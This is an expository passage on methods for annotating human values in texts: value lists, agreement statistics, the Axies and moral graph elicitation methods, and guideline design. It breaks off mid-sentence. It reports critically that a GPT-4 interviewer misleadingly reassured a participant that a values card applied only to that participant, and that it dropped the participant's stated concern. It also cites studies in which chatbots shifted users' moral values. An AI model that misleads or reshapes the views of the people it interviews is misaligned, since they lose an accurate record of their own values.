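# Collecting human value judgements by guided annotation, and how reliable the labels are

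## Values, value labels and the steps of annotation

Value annotation means reading texts, opinions or AI responses and recording which human values they express, or which one is better. Social scientists use these records to study public debate, and computer scientists use them to train and test language models. The readers, called annotators, can label the same short text differently. One argument in a public dataset favours a multi-party political system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator labelled it with universalism, roughly a concern for the welfare of everyone, and another with achievement and personal security. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) suggests how each may have chosen. The first may have thought that a multi-party system can give all people equal opportunities, and the second that it can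 deal with problems better than a single party would and so leave citizens safer. Both readings are sensible. The argument doesn't say why fresh ideas are good, so each annotator had to supply a reason, and the values they chose followed from it.

The argument here is an item, the single thing an annotator labels. "Universalism" is a value label, a recorded judgement that the item expresses a given value. In other projects, the label records that something is good, bad or better than an alternative. Annotators usually choose from a fixed value list with names and definitions, and work from annotation guidelines, which are written definitions, rules and examples that explain how to label.

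### What counts as a value

Many of these lists go back to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* lists five features of values. Values are beliefs bound up with emotion, and they refer to desirable goals. They apply across situations, unlike norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions or objects. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. Each person also ranks their values, so two people can hold the same values and still choose differently.

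This definition of a value excludes many needs and preferences. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) repeats Schwartz's contrast between values, such as security and independence, and things that are not values, such as thirst and a preference for blue ties. Thirst ends with a drink, and a preference for blue ties affects only the choice of ties. The paper then applies the definition to an argument that social media is good for us because it makes life much easier, though it might make people less polite. A reader has to grant that a comfortable life is desirable in general to follow this argument, and also has to rank comfort above politeness to agree with it. An annotator therefore finds two values in one sentence, one of which the speaker is willing to give up.

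### Schwartz's circle and moral foundations theory

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the ten basic values that Schwartz proposed in 1992 into 19 narrower ones.

| Basic value | Goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
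| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image), which borders on security |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
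| Tradition | Keeping cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle, roughly in the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and a person can usually pursue both at once. Seeking success, for example, tends to fit well with seeking status. Values far apart conflict. Pursuing one's own success takes time away from helping people in need, and seeking novelty undermines old customs. Two oppositions summarise the pattern. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition).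 Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022) calls some of the specific conflicts, such as power against universalism, near-universal. The 2012 study tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. Its analyses distinguished all 19 and largely supported the predicted order.

The boundaries between neighbouring values are blurred. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his division of the circle of values was arbitrary, and he and his co-authors have since compared it to the circle of colours, where blue shades into green. Tradition and conformity, for example, both involve giving way to other people's expectations, and differ mainly in whether one defers to customs and religion or to parents, teachers and bosses. A sentence about a woman who marries in church because her parents expect it fits both. The list itself therefore causes some disagreement. In *Which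 Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people with the ten definitions at hand picked the same main value for only 62.4% of texts.

The multi-party argument is different because universalism and achievement lie on opposite sides of the circle. Kiesel and colleagues speak of the values "behind" arguments because people often argue without naming any. Their example is the claim that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, even someone who felt forced into it. A reader may connect this claim with behaving properly or with having a safe country, though neither phrase appears in the text. Readers who have to reconstruct the reasoning themselves can choose labels from anywhere on the circle.

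The main alternative to Schwartz is moral foundations theory. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) compares moral intuitions to taste, since every cuisine has to appeal to the same five kinds of receptor on the tongue. It proposes five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each responds to an old problem of social life, such as protecting children (care) or avoiding disease (sanctity). The theory describes what people moralise about and takes no position on what is right. Its founders expected the list to change, and *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues) later used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality (the same treatment for all) and proportionality (rewards in line with contribution), which brought the number of foundations to six.

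An annotator with this list looks for different things. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), which uses Schwartz's values for its dataset of political texts, describes the foundations as intuitions that a perceived moral violation typically sets off. That suits a search for moralised language. Schwartz's values also cover goals that aren't especially moral, such as power. "New and fresh ideas" could go under several of Schwartz's headings, including stimulation. Among the five foundations, only fairness seems a plausible fit, and only for the reader who was thinking of equal opportunity.

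### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers ask annotators three different questions about values: which values a text expresses, which values its author holds, and what the annotators themselves think is right or better.

Annotators identify a value from what the text says, whether or not the text supports that value. Under the guidelines in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), annotators label the sentence "I never went to church" as expressing tradition, even though it contradicts that value, and record the negative stance separately. Similarly, Scharfbillig and colleagues have annotators mark whether a text presents each value as attained or constrained.

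A "correct" label could be the one a careful reader of the guidelines would derive from the definitions, or it could be an accurate report of what a particular reader sees. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) lean to the second view. They give the example of a social media post reading "Not all disabilities are visible!" All their annotators saw universal concern in it and none saw tradition, but they split over humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about one's conclusions on other people, and Epstein and colleagues count both readings as valid. Which reading is better supported depends on the definition of humility. Schwartz defines it as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, which arguably favours the annotators who saw little of it in the post, while the everyday sense of the word favours the others.

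Inferring an author's values means labelling the person, not just the text. The label "tradition" on the sentence "I never went to church" doesn't show whether the writer is proud of it or sorry. Researchers usually check inferred values against a questionnaire in which people rate how closely short descriptions resemble them. *Value Portrait* (2025) treats these ratings as the ground truth, but acknowledges that people may lack insight into their own values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from their chats, and its scores matched their questionnaire scores moderately well, with a rank correlation of about 0.58. One participant rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2, an error the study attributes to the model drawing a conclusion from his silence on the subject. The questionnaire is also open to dispute,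 because when participants compared charts of the two sets of scores without knowing which was which, a quarter thought the model's chart described them better.

Some tasks ask for annotators' own judgement, such as whether an act is wrong or which of two AI responses is better. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, separate this kind of evaluation from labelling, and note that agreement between people is not necessarily meaningful for preferences. If one person prefers the blunt answer and another the kind one, neither has made a mistake. A label can still be wrong if the annotator clicked carelessly or was the wrong source, as when a project wants human preferences and an AI system supplies the answers. If the project provides a rubric, a correct label applies it faithfully.

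In practice, the questions are hard to keep separate. Epstein and colleagues asked annotators which values posts expressed, but for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly an annotator held the value predicted whether they would find it in a post. The researchers suspect that people project their own values onto what they read. The eight include achievement and personal security, the two values that one reader found in the multi-party argument.

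### From value list to final label

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had run or worked on annotation projects. They describe annotation as a loop in which a team designs the task, collects labels and checks them, then either goes back to fix something or settles on the final labels.

Designing a value annotation task starts with a list of values. Kiesel and colleagues took Schwartz's values, added some from three other surveys and ended with 54 specific ones, such as "be polite" and "have a comfortable life". The next step is to choose the items to label and decide how much text counts as one. Harvey and colleagues interviewed someone who had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team moved from single sentences to longer passages because it expected better agreement. As a result, a remark repeated three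 times counted only once, although repetition affects listeners.

Then the team finds its annotators. Kiesel and colleagues had three crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) label each argument. Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited 66 researchers who study values, and Epstein and colleagues recruited 1,079 Americans, with a median of six labelling each post. The team also has to decide whether its instructions ask annotators to apply one stated interpretation (prescriptive guidelines) or to use their own (descriptive guidelines).

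Labelling takes several forms. Some projects make annotators choose one main value. Kiesel and colleagues asked annotators to decide on all 54 values for each of 5,270 arguments, about 850,000 judgements in total. Epstein and colleagues used ratings. To save effort, their annotators first marked which broad regions of the circle were present, then considered the narrower values only within those regions.

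After labelling, the team calculates inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different people gave the same label to the same item, usually with a statistic that corrects for chance. If agreement is low, the remedy depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues would retrain or replace annotators who ignored the instructions, but would rewrite instructions that leave a case undecided. Sometimes the text itself contains too little information for training to help, as seems to be true of the multi-party argument.

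The last step is to decide the final label. A team can take the majority answer or use adjudication, where another person settles the disagreement. Scharfbillig and colleagues had 21 experienced curators for this. A team can also keep all the answers as proportions, which is called a soft label. Several researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues believed their items were genuinely ambiguous, but still produced a single label because the next stage of the work required one.

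### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. In annotation, the repeat can be a different person labelling the same item, or the same person labelling it again, which tests intra-annotator agreement. Validity is whether the label captures what the team intended.

Annotators can agree perfectly on a wrong label. Suppose three annotators mark tradition whenever a sentence contains a religious word. All three would mark it for "The bakery is opposite the church," and would do so again a month later. The label is wrong because the sentence describes where a bakery is and expresses no belief about what is desirable. An agreement statistic cannot reveal this error, so somebody has to check the sentence against the definition. Some of the researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had encountered this reliance on keywords. Eight of the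 ten said they read a sample of labels to see whether they looked right, though teams seldom document such checks.

Validity can also improve with little change in agreement. Scharfbillig and colleagues concede that experts typically agree with one another only modestly more than non-experts do. They defend using experts, arguing that experts' judgements are more consistent and closer to the theory. A team that looked only at agreement would have little reason to recruit them.

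How worrying low agreement is depends on what the annotators were asked. If the guidelines allow one correct main value per sentence and two people choose different ones, at least one of them is wrong. If they were asked what they personally prefer, both may be right, and it is more useful to ask the same people again. Harvey and colleagues note that repeat labelling may help distinguish real differences of view from random error. If the two readers of the multi-party argument had given the same answers a month later, that would have been evidence of two settled readings, whereas if they had swapped labels, their disagreement would have looked much more like noise.

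## Guiding people to a list of values

The two readers of the multi-party argument picked from Schwartz's values, which he designed to fit any subject and which therefore include nothing about party systems. A list written for debates about democracy might have offered them fair representation and effective government. They could still have disagreed, but a political scientist would have learned more from the disagreement.

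### General lists and lists for one context

*What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) calls a value context-specific if it matters in a particular context and is defined for that context. On social media, for example, privacy is control over who collects and spreads information about you, whereas elsewhere it can mean being left alone. People also rank values differently in different contexts. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic.

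The main argument for lists of values specific to a topic is practical. When a council is planning a move to green energy, Liscio and colleagues expect that residents would find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction. They also expect that the council would learn more from the answer.

A general list has advantages too. Researchers can use it to compare subjects and countries, and psychologists have tested Schwartz's values for decades. A list for energy policy in one municipality doesn't allow such comparisons, and someone has to create it first. Such a list also stretches the definition of a value. Values in Schwartz's sense must apply across situations, and landscape preservation looks more like a concern for nature or tradition applied to a specific situation, such as a proposed wind farm. Liscio and colleagues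 deliberately drop this requirement but keep Schwartz's others. The 54 values of Kiesel and colleagues fall in between, since they are narrower than Schwartz's but suit any subject.

### How Axies works

Liscio and colleagues developed Axies (Greek for "values"), a method in which a small group of annotators reads real opinions on a subject, names the values behind them and merges the results into one list. This way, the annotators don't have to think up values in the abstract.

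The opinions came from two Dutch surveys in spring 2020, one on lifting Covid restrictions and one on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants chose among policies and could explain their choices. One participant, who wanted nursing homes to reopen to visitors, wrote that "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona". An annotator records a value as a name with a few keywords, such as "mental health" with "loneliness" and "stress", and the name doesn't have to appear in the opinion.

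The Covid survey yielded 59,461 opinions, far too many to read, so software selects which ones to show each annotator. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each opinion into a vector of 768 numbers, with similar vectors for sentences that have similar meanings. The software also creates a vector for each value by adding the vectors of its name and keywords and scaling the sum to length 1. The distance between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

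Each unread opinion $o$ has a score $d_o$, which measures how far it is from anything covered so far. All scores start at infinity, so the first opinion is a random pick. Once the annotator has dealt with an opinion $o^*$ and perhaps added some new values $V_{\text{new}}$, the software updates every score:

$$d_o \leftarrow \min\Big(d_o,\ \mathrm{dist}(o, o^*),\ \min_{v \in V_{\text{new}}} \mathrm{dist}(o, v)\Big)$$

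It then shows the opinion with the highest score. Because of the minimum, an opinion scores high only if it is far from every opinion already shown and from every value already named.

This small example uses invented distances. An annotator reads opinion A, that nursing homes should admit visitors, and adds the value "mental health". Three opinions remain.

| Unread opinion | Distance to A | Distance to "mental health" | New score |
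|---|---|---|---|
| B: Nobody should die alone in a care home | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C: Shops must reopen before their owners go bankrupt | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| D: Students shut in their rooms are getting depressed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The software shows C next. If it compared opinions only with other opinions, it would show D, although the annotator already has a value for it. Suppose the annotator reads C and adds "economic security". If B and D are both at least 0.6 from C and from the new value, their scores stay at 0.3 and 0.2, so the software shows B before D. With several annotators, the software counts an opinion as covered once anyone in the group has seen it, so the group covers more of the survey, but it uses each annotator's values only for that annotator.

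This saves a lot of reading, but the distances reflect what sentences are about, and only indirectly which values they express. "Open the churches" and "Keep the churches closed" probably get similar vectors, though their writers may care about different things. As a result, an annotator who has read one might not reach the other for a long time.

Annotators stop when new opinions no longer change their lists, and a chart of their recent actions helps them judge this. They can also call up opinions close to a value to improve its wording. In the study, each person spent a little over an hour per subject on this stage and found about 11 values for Covid and 13 for energy.

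The group then meets. The software pools the individual lists and presents the most similar pair of values first, since similar values are likely to merge and every merger leaves fewer pairs to discuss. The people who proposed the two values explain them, if necessary by going back to the opinions that prompted them. The group can merge the pair, reword one or both values to sharpen the difference, or leave them unchanged, in which case the software does not present the pair again. At the end, the group checks the list against Schwartz's features of values and writes a defining goal for each value, which states what someone who holds it wants. The goal for economic prosperity was "Being able to pay and afford what you need". Each meeting lasted about two hours.

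Two groups of three people made a list for each subject.

| Subject | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Covid | Autonomy; being social; care; control; economic prosperity; enjoyment; fairness; feasibility; nuclear family; safety; well-being | Acceptance of misbehaviour; autonomy; belonging to a group; conformity; economic security; equality; mental health; pleasure; safety and health |
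| Energy | Community; distributional justice; distrust; effectiveness; energy independence; equal opportunities; guidance; innovation; landscape preservation; planning for rainy days; regional benefits; representation; support; sustainability | Community; fairness; free market economy; freedom; inevitability; initiative; involvement; local benefit; nature and landscape; organisational leadership; support; technical reliability; technological innovation |

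Some of these are hardly values. People don't usually find inevitability desirable, and distrust is defined as the goal that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems, which sounds more like a political opinion. Opinions contain much besides values, and the final check evidently didn't remove all of it.

### Testing the lists

Liscio and colleagues had two policy experts, both graduate students, rate how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. For both Covid and energy policy, the experts rated the Axies values for that topic well above Schwartz's ten. They saw the values in random order without their sources, but they had already rated the Axies values in an earlier version of the study, so they may have noticed which ten were new.

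The researchers then recruited 115 crowdworkers and kept the 72 who passed their attention checks. Each worked with a single list. They found the Covid values about as clear as Schwartz's, but the energy values less clear, and distrust the least clear of all. The crowdworkers then labelled 100 opinions from each survey, with three people per opinion for each list. They applied the context-specific values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about them, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement among several annotators for chance. Agreement was still generally low. For Schwartz's values it was poor on average, and only two values reached the level conventionally called fair. For the Axies values, agreement was fair for many and substantial for a few. Liscio and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task, especially for untrained people, and note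 that some values came up too rarely to judge.

The crowdworkers agreed more about the energy values than about Schwartz's, even though they found the energy values less clear. Most people understand a Schwartz value such as security, but to decide whether it lies behind a remark about wind turbines, they have to infer the writer's reasoning. They have to infer less for an energy value such as landscape preservation.

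It may also encourage people to label by matching words. The list-makers took their names and keywords from opinions much like the ones the crowdworkers labelled, so a worker who saw "economy" in an opinion could choose economic prosperity from that word alone. Workers who all do this will agree with one another whether or not the label is right, and the study did not check the labels against an independent standard. For energy, workers may also have used the Axies values more often because the two Axies lists offered more choices, with 14 and 13 values against Schwartz's ten. List length can't explain the Covid result, where the Axies lists had 11 and 9 values.

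A bigger problem is that Liscio and colleagues drew the test opinions from the same surveys that had produced the lists. The list-makers had probably read few of the 100 Covid opinions, given how many the survey contained. But all of these opinions came from the same country and the same week, and concerned the same policy options. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that a list made from a survey suits that survey better than Schwartz's list does. That is useful to anyone with a survey to label. It is unclear whether the Covid list would suit opinions from another country, or from the Netherlands a year later. It would also help to give some annotators Schwartz's ten values with keywords and definitions rewritten for Covid. If they agreed as well as annotators using the Covid list, the wording would explain the better agreement, not the new values.

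It is also unclear how much the software contributed. Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah (2022), in *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, leave a comparison with a fully manual version to future work. Their conclusion that Axies gives consistent lists whoever the annotators are seems too strong. Only the second group listed conformity for Covid, and only the second group listed freedom and a free market economy for energy. An annotator using the first group's energy list could not record either of those by name.

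The evidence for consistency comes from the crowdworkers' labels. For each pair of values, one from each group's list, the researchers divided the number of opinions with both labels by the number with at least one of them, a ratio called Jaccard similarity. Every value had a similarity above zero with at least one value in the other group's list, but a single shared opinion is enough for that. If one value applies to 10 opinions and another to 15, and they have one opinion in common, the similarity is 1/24, or about 0.04. Schwartz's values almost pass the same test, since only conformity had no match in one of the four lists, yet Liscio and colleagues describe their overlap with the Axies values as low. The two groups were also very alike, as all six people did research related to values, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35. People with other backgrounds, such as retired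 farmers in Súdwest-Fryslân, might have produced a rather different list for energy.

Software can now do more of the reading. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations* (2024) presents a method that finds values in texts automatically. Its developers describe its performance as human-level, and it found some values they had not expected. A list made this way would need the same test on new texts.

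### Interviewing people about their own values

The Axies annotators had to guess what strangers cared about from a sentence or two, whereas an interviewer can ask people directly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use a chatbot as the interviewer. Their method, called moral graph elicitation, is meant to collect values that a language model could follow when it answers difficult questions. They tried it on a sample of 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

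Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, provided that those things matter for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the intimacy counts towards a value. The definition is much narrower than Schwartz's and splits familiar words into several values. Honesty, for example, can mean watching for the limits of one's evidence or for phrases that the listener could misunderstand.

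People seldom describe their values like this unprompted, so the GPT-4 chatbot guides them. It usually starts by asking what they pay attention to when they make a choice based on the value they have in mind. If they reply with a rule or a slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If they are stuck, it can ask for a story from their own lives or, failing that, one about somebody they admire. It then turns the answers into a values card with a title, a one-sentence instruction to ChatGPT and a short list of things to attend to. Participants can ask for changes to the card. About 97% of participants got a card, and the process typically took 15 minutes.

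If an existing card means the same thing, the software shows the participant that card instead. This left 85 different values. Participants then judged which values were wiser than others. A new value counts as wiser than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new one clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the character had become wiser. In one story, someone who believes in discipline realises, while talking with a friend about astronomy, that curiosity is a better route to achievement. When a majority agreed that the character had become wiser, the researchers recorded a link from one value to the other. The resulting network of 100 links is called the moral graph.

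GPT-4 had instructions to make the change in each story look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. One way to test this would be to show other participants a story in which someone who values curiosity comes to value discipline.

### Did participants recognise their values?

Liscio and colleagues did not ask the survey participants whether the lists captured what they cared about. Klingefjord and colleagues did, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 or above counted as agreement, and they report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. They also showed people where their value was in the graph, between one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% thought the position fair. In an appendix, they describe this 89% as people who endorsed the wiser value ahead of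 their own. That is a stronger claim than the question supports, because participants could think the position fair and still prefer their own value.

For comparison, two further samples of 300 people used pol.is, a website where participants submit statements and vote on each other's. They gave lower ratings on all the questions the researchers compared. Part of the gap may come from personal attention, because a chatbot that asks about your life and writes up your answers in flattering terms is likely to leave a better impression than a voting page.

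People may also accept a card that isn't especially theirs. When the software replaced new cards with existing ones, 95% of participants felt the card they received represented them well. In another check, participants were shown a mixture of cards and chose the values they thought wise for their question. They picked cards from interviews on the same question 38.2% of the time and cards from interviews on the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could equally mean that the cards are less specific to their contexts than the method intends. However, the software had already selected cards close to each participant's own, which would narrow any difference. A stricter test of recognition would show people their own card beside a stranger's and ask which was theirs.

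The one interview the researchers reproduce in full gives more reason for doubt. The participant begins by telling the girl not to have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and it would be murder. When the chatbot asks for personal experience, the participant recalls once fearing a pregnancy, being ready to end it and later maturing in faith. The chatbot produces a card called "Religious Adherence", which instructs ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objects that it should apply only to Christians, since it would be wrong to encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist in a false religion. The chatbot replies that the card is only about its conversations with this participant, who finally accepts it, "but only with fellow Christians". The card doesn't include that condition, and it leaves out the sanctity of life, which was the participant's first concern. The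 chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the exercise was meant to guide a model that talks to everyone.

Klingefjord and colleagues count this interview as a success. They regard "abortion is murder" as an ideological statement and want the personal value that led someone to it. This approach has some merit, since people often pick up slogans from their political side, and opponents who reject a slogan may still respect the concern behind it. But this participant may simply believe that abortion kills a person, and care about that more than about religious adherence in general. If the interviewer replaces a divisive belief with one that most people can accept, some of the agreement in the final graph comes from the replacement.

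The follow-up, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), extends the approach from AI systems to the institutions that shape them. It argues for "thick" models of value, which separate lasting values from passing preferences, but it is a position paper and does not report a second trial.

### What an interview can miss or change

Endorsement is a weak test of accuracy. In *AI and My Values*, 13 of the 20 participants ended up convinced that AI can understand human values, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition compared with participants' questionnaire answers.

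A harder test is whether an interview helps to predict what people choose. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and a second model tried to predict their answers from the interview transcripts. It got 40.0% right, compared with 39.2% when it knew nothing about the person and 40.7% for guessing the most common answer. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than fixed ones. In 85% of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues examined, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. People had described relevant fears, habits and principles, but in terms too general to show which option they would choose.

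This was not a test of moral graph elicitation, which asks what a person would attend to in one situation. That method is closer to what Su and colleagues recommend, which is asking about past behaviour in situations similar to the ones of interest. However, their own fixed questions partly followed that recommendation and still didn't improve the predictions, and nobody has shown that a values card does.

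An interviewer can also change the values it is supposed to record. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people completed a Schwartz questionnaire three times: after giving advice on a dilemma, after discussing a second dilemma with a language model, and after a third dilemma without AI. The conversations temporarily shifted their priorities towards values with a personal focus. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that outlast the session. Its participants rated how immoral eight events were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the events with a chatbot, talked about neutral subjects in the other rounds, and rated all eight events again about two weeks later.

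Neither experiment was designed to record people's values through an interview, and the size of the effect may depend on what the chatbot says. But Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants left with a clearer idea of what was important to them, and people whose views had just shifted might say the same. A questionnaire before and after the interview would help to show whether it had clarified participants' views or changed them.

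## Writing the instructions and the question

Annotators who label thousands of texts usually work alone from written guidelines, with no interviewer to rephrase a question they misunderstand. The team therefore has to decide in advance what it wants from them, starting with whether they should all apply one stated interpretation or each give their own.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

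The distinction between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines comes from research on hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argued that every team should choose one kind and state which. They consider neither kind better in general. A social media company that removes posts under a content policy needs prescriptive guidelines, because its labels must follow the policy whatever the annotators think of it. A researcher studying how people's ideas of hate speech differ needs the annotators' own opinions, and therefore descriptive guidelines.

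Prescriptive rules make disagreements easier to settle and the team's choices easier to criticise. Someone who thinks a dataset defines tradition too broadly can point to the faulty sentence in the guidelines. But the rules take work to write, and even long guidelines, such as the 300 pages for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021, never cover every case. Annotators fill the gaps with personal judgement. Somebody also has to choose the belief that annotators will apply, and people with minority views may have no say in the choice.

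Descriptive labels work like a detailed survey. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which people from eight countries differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but all considered support for mass murder very harmful. Annotators applying one set of rules would not have revealed that contrast. But a survey needs respondents who represent some population, which can take dozens or hundreds of people per item. One project used 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts.

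The case for prescriptive guidelines is good when annotators are looking for Schwartz's values in texts, because his theory already defines those values. A researcher who compares humility across countries needs the word to mean the same thing each time. No comparable theory settles which of two AI responses is better, so a team that writes strict rules for that task is itself deciding what "better" means.

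### An experiment with 200 posts

To show how much the guidelines matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 UK crowdworkers into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group had different instructions.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
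| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Disregard personal feelings; follow a link to detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The percentages look high even in the first and third groups because one label was used most of the time. The figures imply that people labelling at random in the observed proportions would have agreed about two-thirds of the time, which is why the kappas of these two groups are low.

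The control group's result is the most useful one for value annotation. Its members had a definition and a question about criteria, yet they agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal opinions did. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance apply their own views, and that detailed guidelines produce high agreement. The guidelines may not explain all of the difference, because only the prescriptive group was also told to set personal feelings aside, but that request alone is unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78.

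Many value projects give annotators a name and a short definition for each value, which is closer to the control condition than to the prescriptive one. If the hate speech result also holds for values, these projects are largely collecting personal readings, whether or not their designers intended to. People probably disagree less about ordinary posts than the low agreement figures suggest, because the researchers chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one.

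### What low agreement means

Under prescriptive guidelines, low agreement means that annotators misapplied the rules or that the rules were inadequate. The team can check disputed items against the guidelines to find out which, then correct the labels or the guidelines. Descriptive guidelines give no correct answer to check against, and annotators may disagree because they hold different beliefs or because some clicked carelessly. Röttger and colleagues argue that an agreement statistic can then at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the annotators worked or how good the dataset is.

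If the team never decided whether to survey annotators' beliefs or have them apply one belief consistently, nobody can tell which interpretation of the labels applies. One of the 11 datasets on abusive language that Röttger and colleagues reviewed came with detailed criteria for hate speech, including whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag. Annotators who apply this criterion are following a rule, but each has to decide alone which hashtags are problematic. Two people can therefore disagree after both following the instructions, and a majority vote between them achieves neither aim.

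Röttger and colleagues say that most earlier datasets ended up in this position. But in their own review, they place nine of the 11 datasets nearer to one kind of guideline or the other, though four of those only moderately. For some datasets, they had to infer the intention from the wording of the questions.

Later readers often have little besides the written instructions to help them interpret the labels. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract what 1,603 computational linguistics papers report about 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers frequently gave the number of labels and how annotators were recruited, but often left out training, adjudication and agreement figures. To check the model, the researchers labelled a small set of papers themselves, using definitions, examples and coding rules refined in group discussions. Before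 adjudication, their agreement was only 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Careful guidelines therefore don't guarantee agreement, even when some of the labels record facts as simple as the number of annotators.

### What value guidelines contain

Guidelines for annotating values start with definitions, because the names of values are ordinary words that people use differently. Examples show what each definition covers and what it excludes. An entry for tradition could pair a sentence in favour of keeping a religious festival with a sentence that only mentions a bakery opposite a church, which expresses no value.

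Borderline rules cover texts that fit two definitions. Suppose a text describes a woman who marries in church because her parents expect it. A rule could require annotators to label only the stated reason, which is conformity, or to label both conformity and tradition. Either rule would improve agreement more than a longer definition of tradition, since a church wedding is already clearly traditional.

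A broader kind of borderline rule limits how much annotators may infer. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a project on sales documents, where a "value" is a selling point, such as lower costs or greater safety. The project's experts had disagreed about sentences like "We are deploying more police officers in the city." One saw a safety measure, another thought of residents' well-being, and a third reasoned that a safer city attracts tourists. They agreed to label a sentence only if it states the benefit explicitly. A sentence saying that automation cuts processing time by 30% is therefore labelled for efficiency, but one that only mentions a platform's "automated incident workflows" is not, even though automation usually saves time.

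Such a rule would remove much of the disagreement about the multi-party argument. Annotators might still label "new and fresh ideas" as stimulation, but they would not label equal opportunity or personal security, since the text mentions neither. The argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted would probably get no value label. An explicit-only rule therefore suits a project that counts how often people openly appeal to values, but it defeats the purpose of one that looks for the values behind arguments.

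Guidelines also have to specify how many values an annotator can assign to a text, including none. Without a "no value" option, annotators have to mislabel any text that expresses no value. An upper limit discourages them from marking every value that seems faintly relevant. But the limit is based on a guess about how many values the texts express, and an annotator who finds seven may drop two because the guidelines describe five as normal.

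### Recording the rule instead of the label

Rules help only if annotators use them, and a label doesn't show whether they did. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose that annotators record the guideline that applies to a text and leave the label to the researchers. In ordinary annotation, a person goes from a text $x$ directly to a set of categories. Ruggeri and colleagues split this into two steps:

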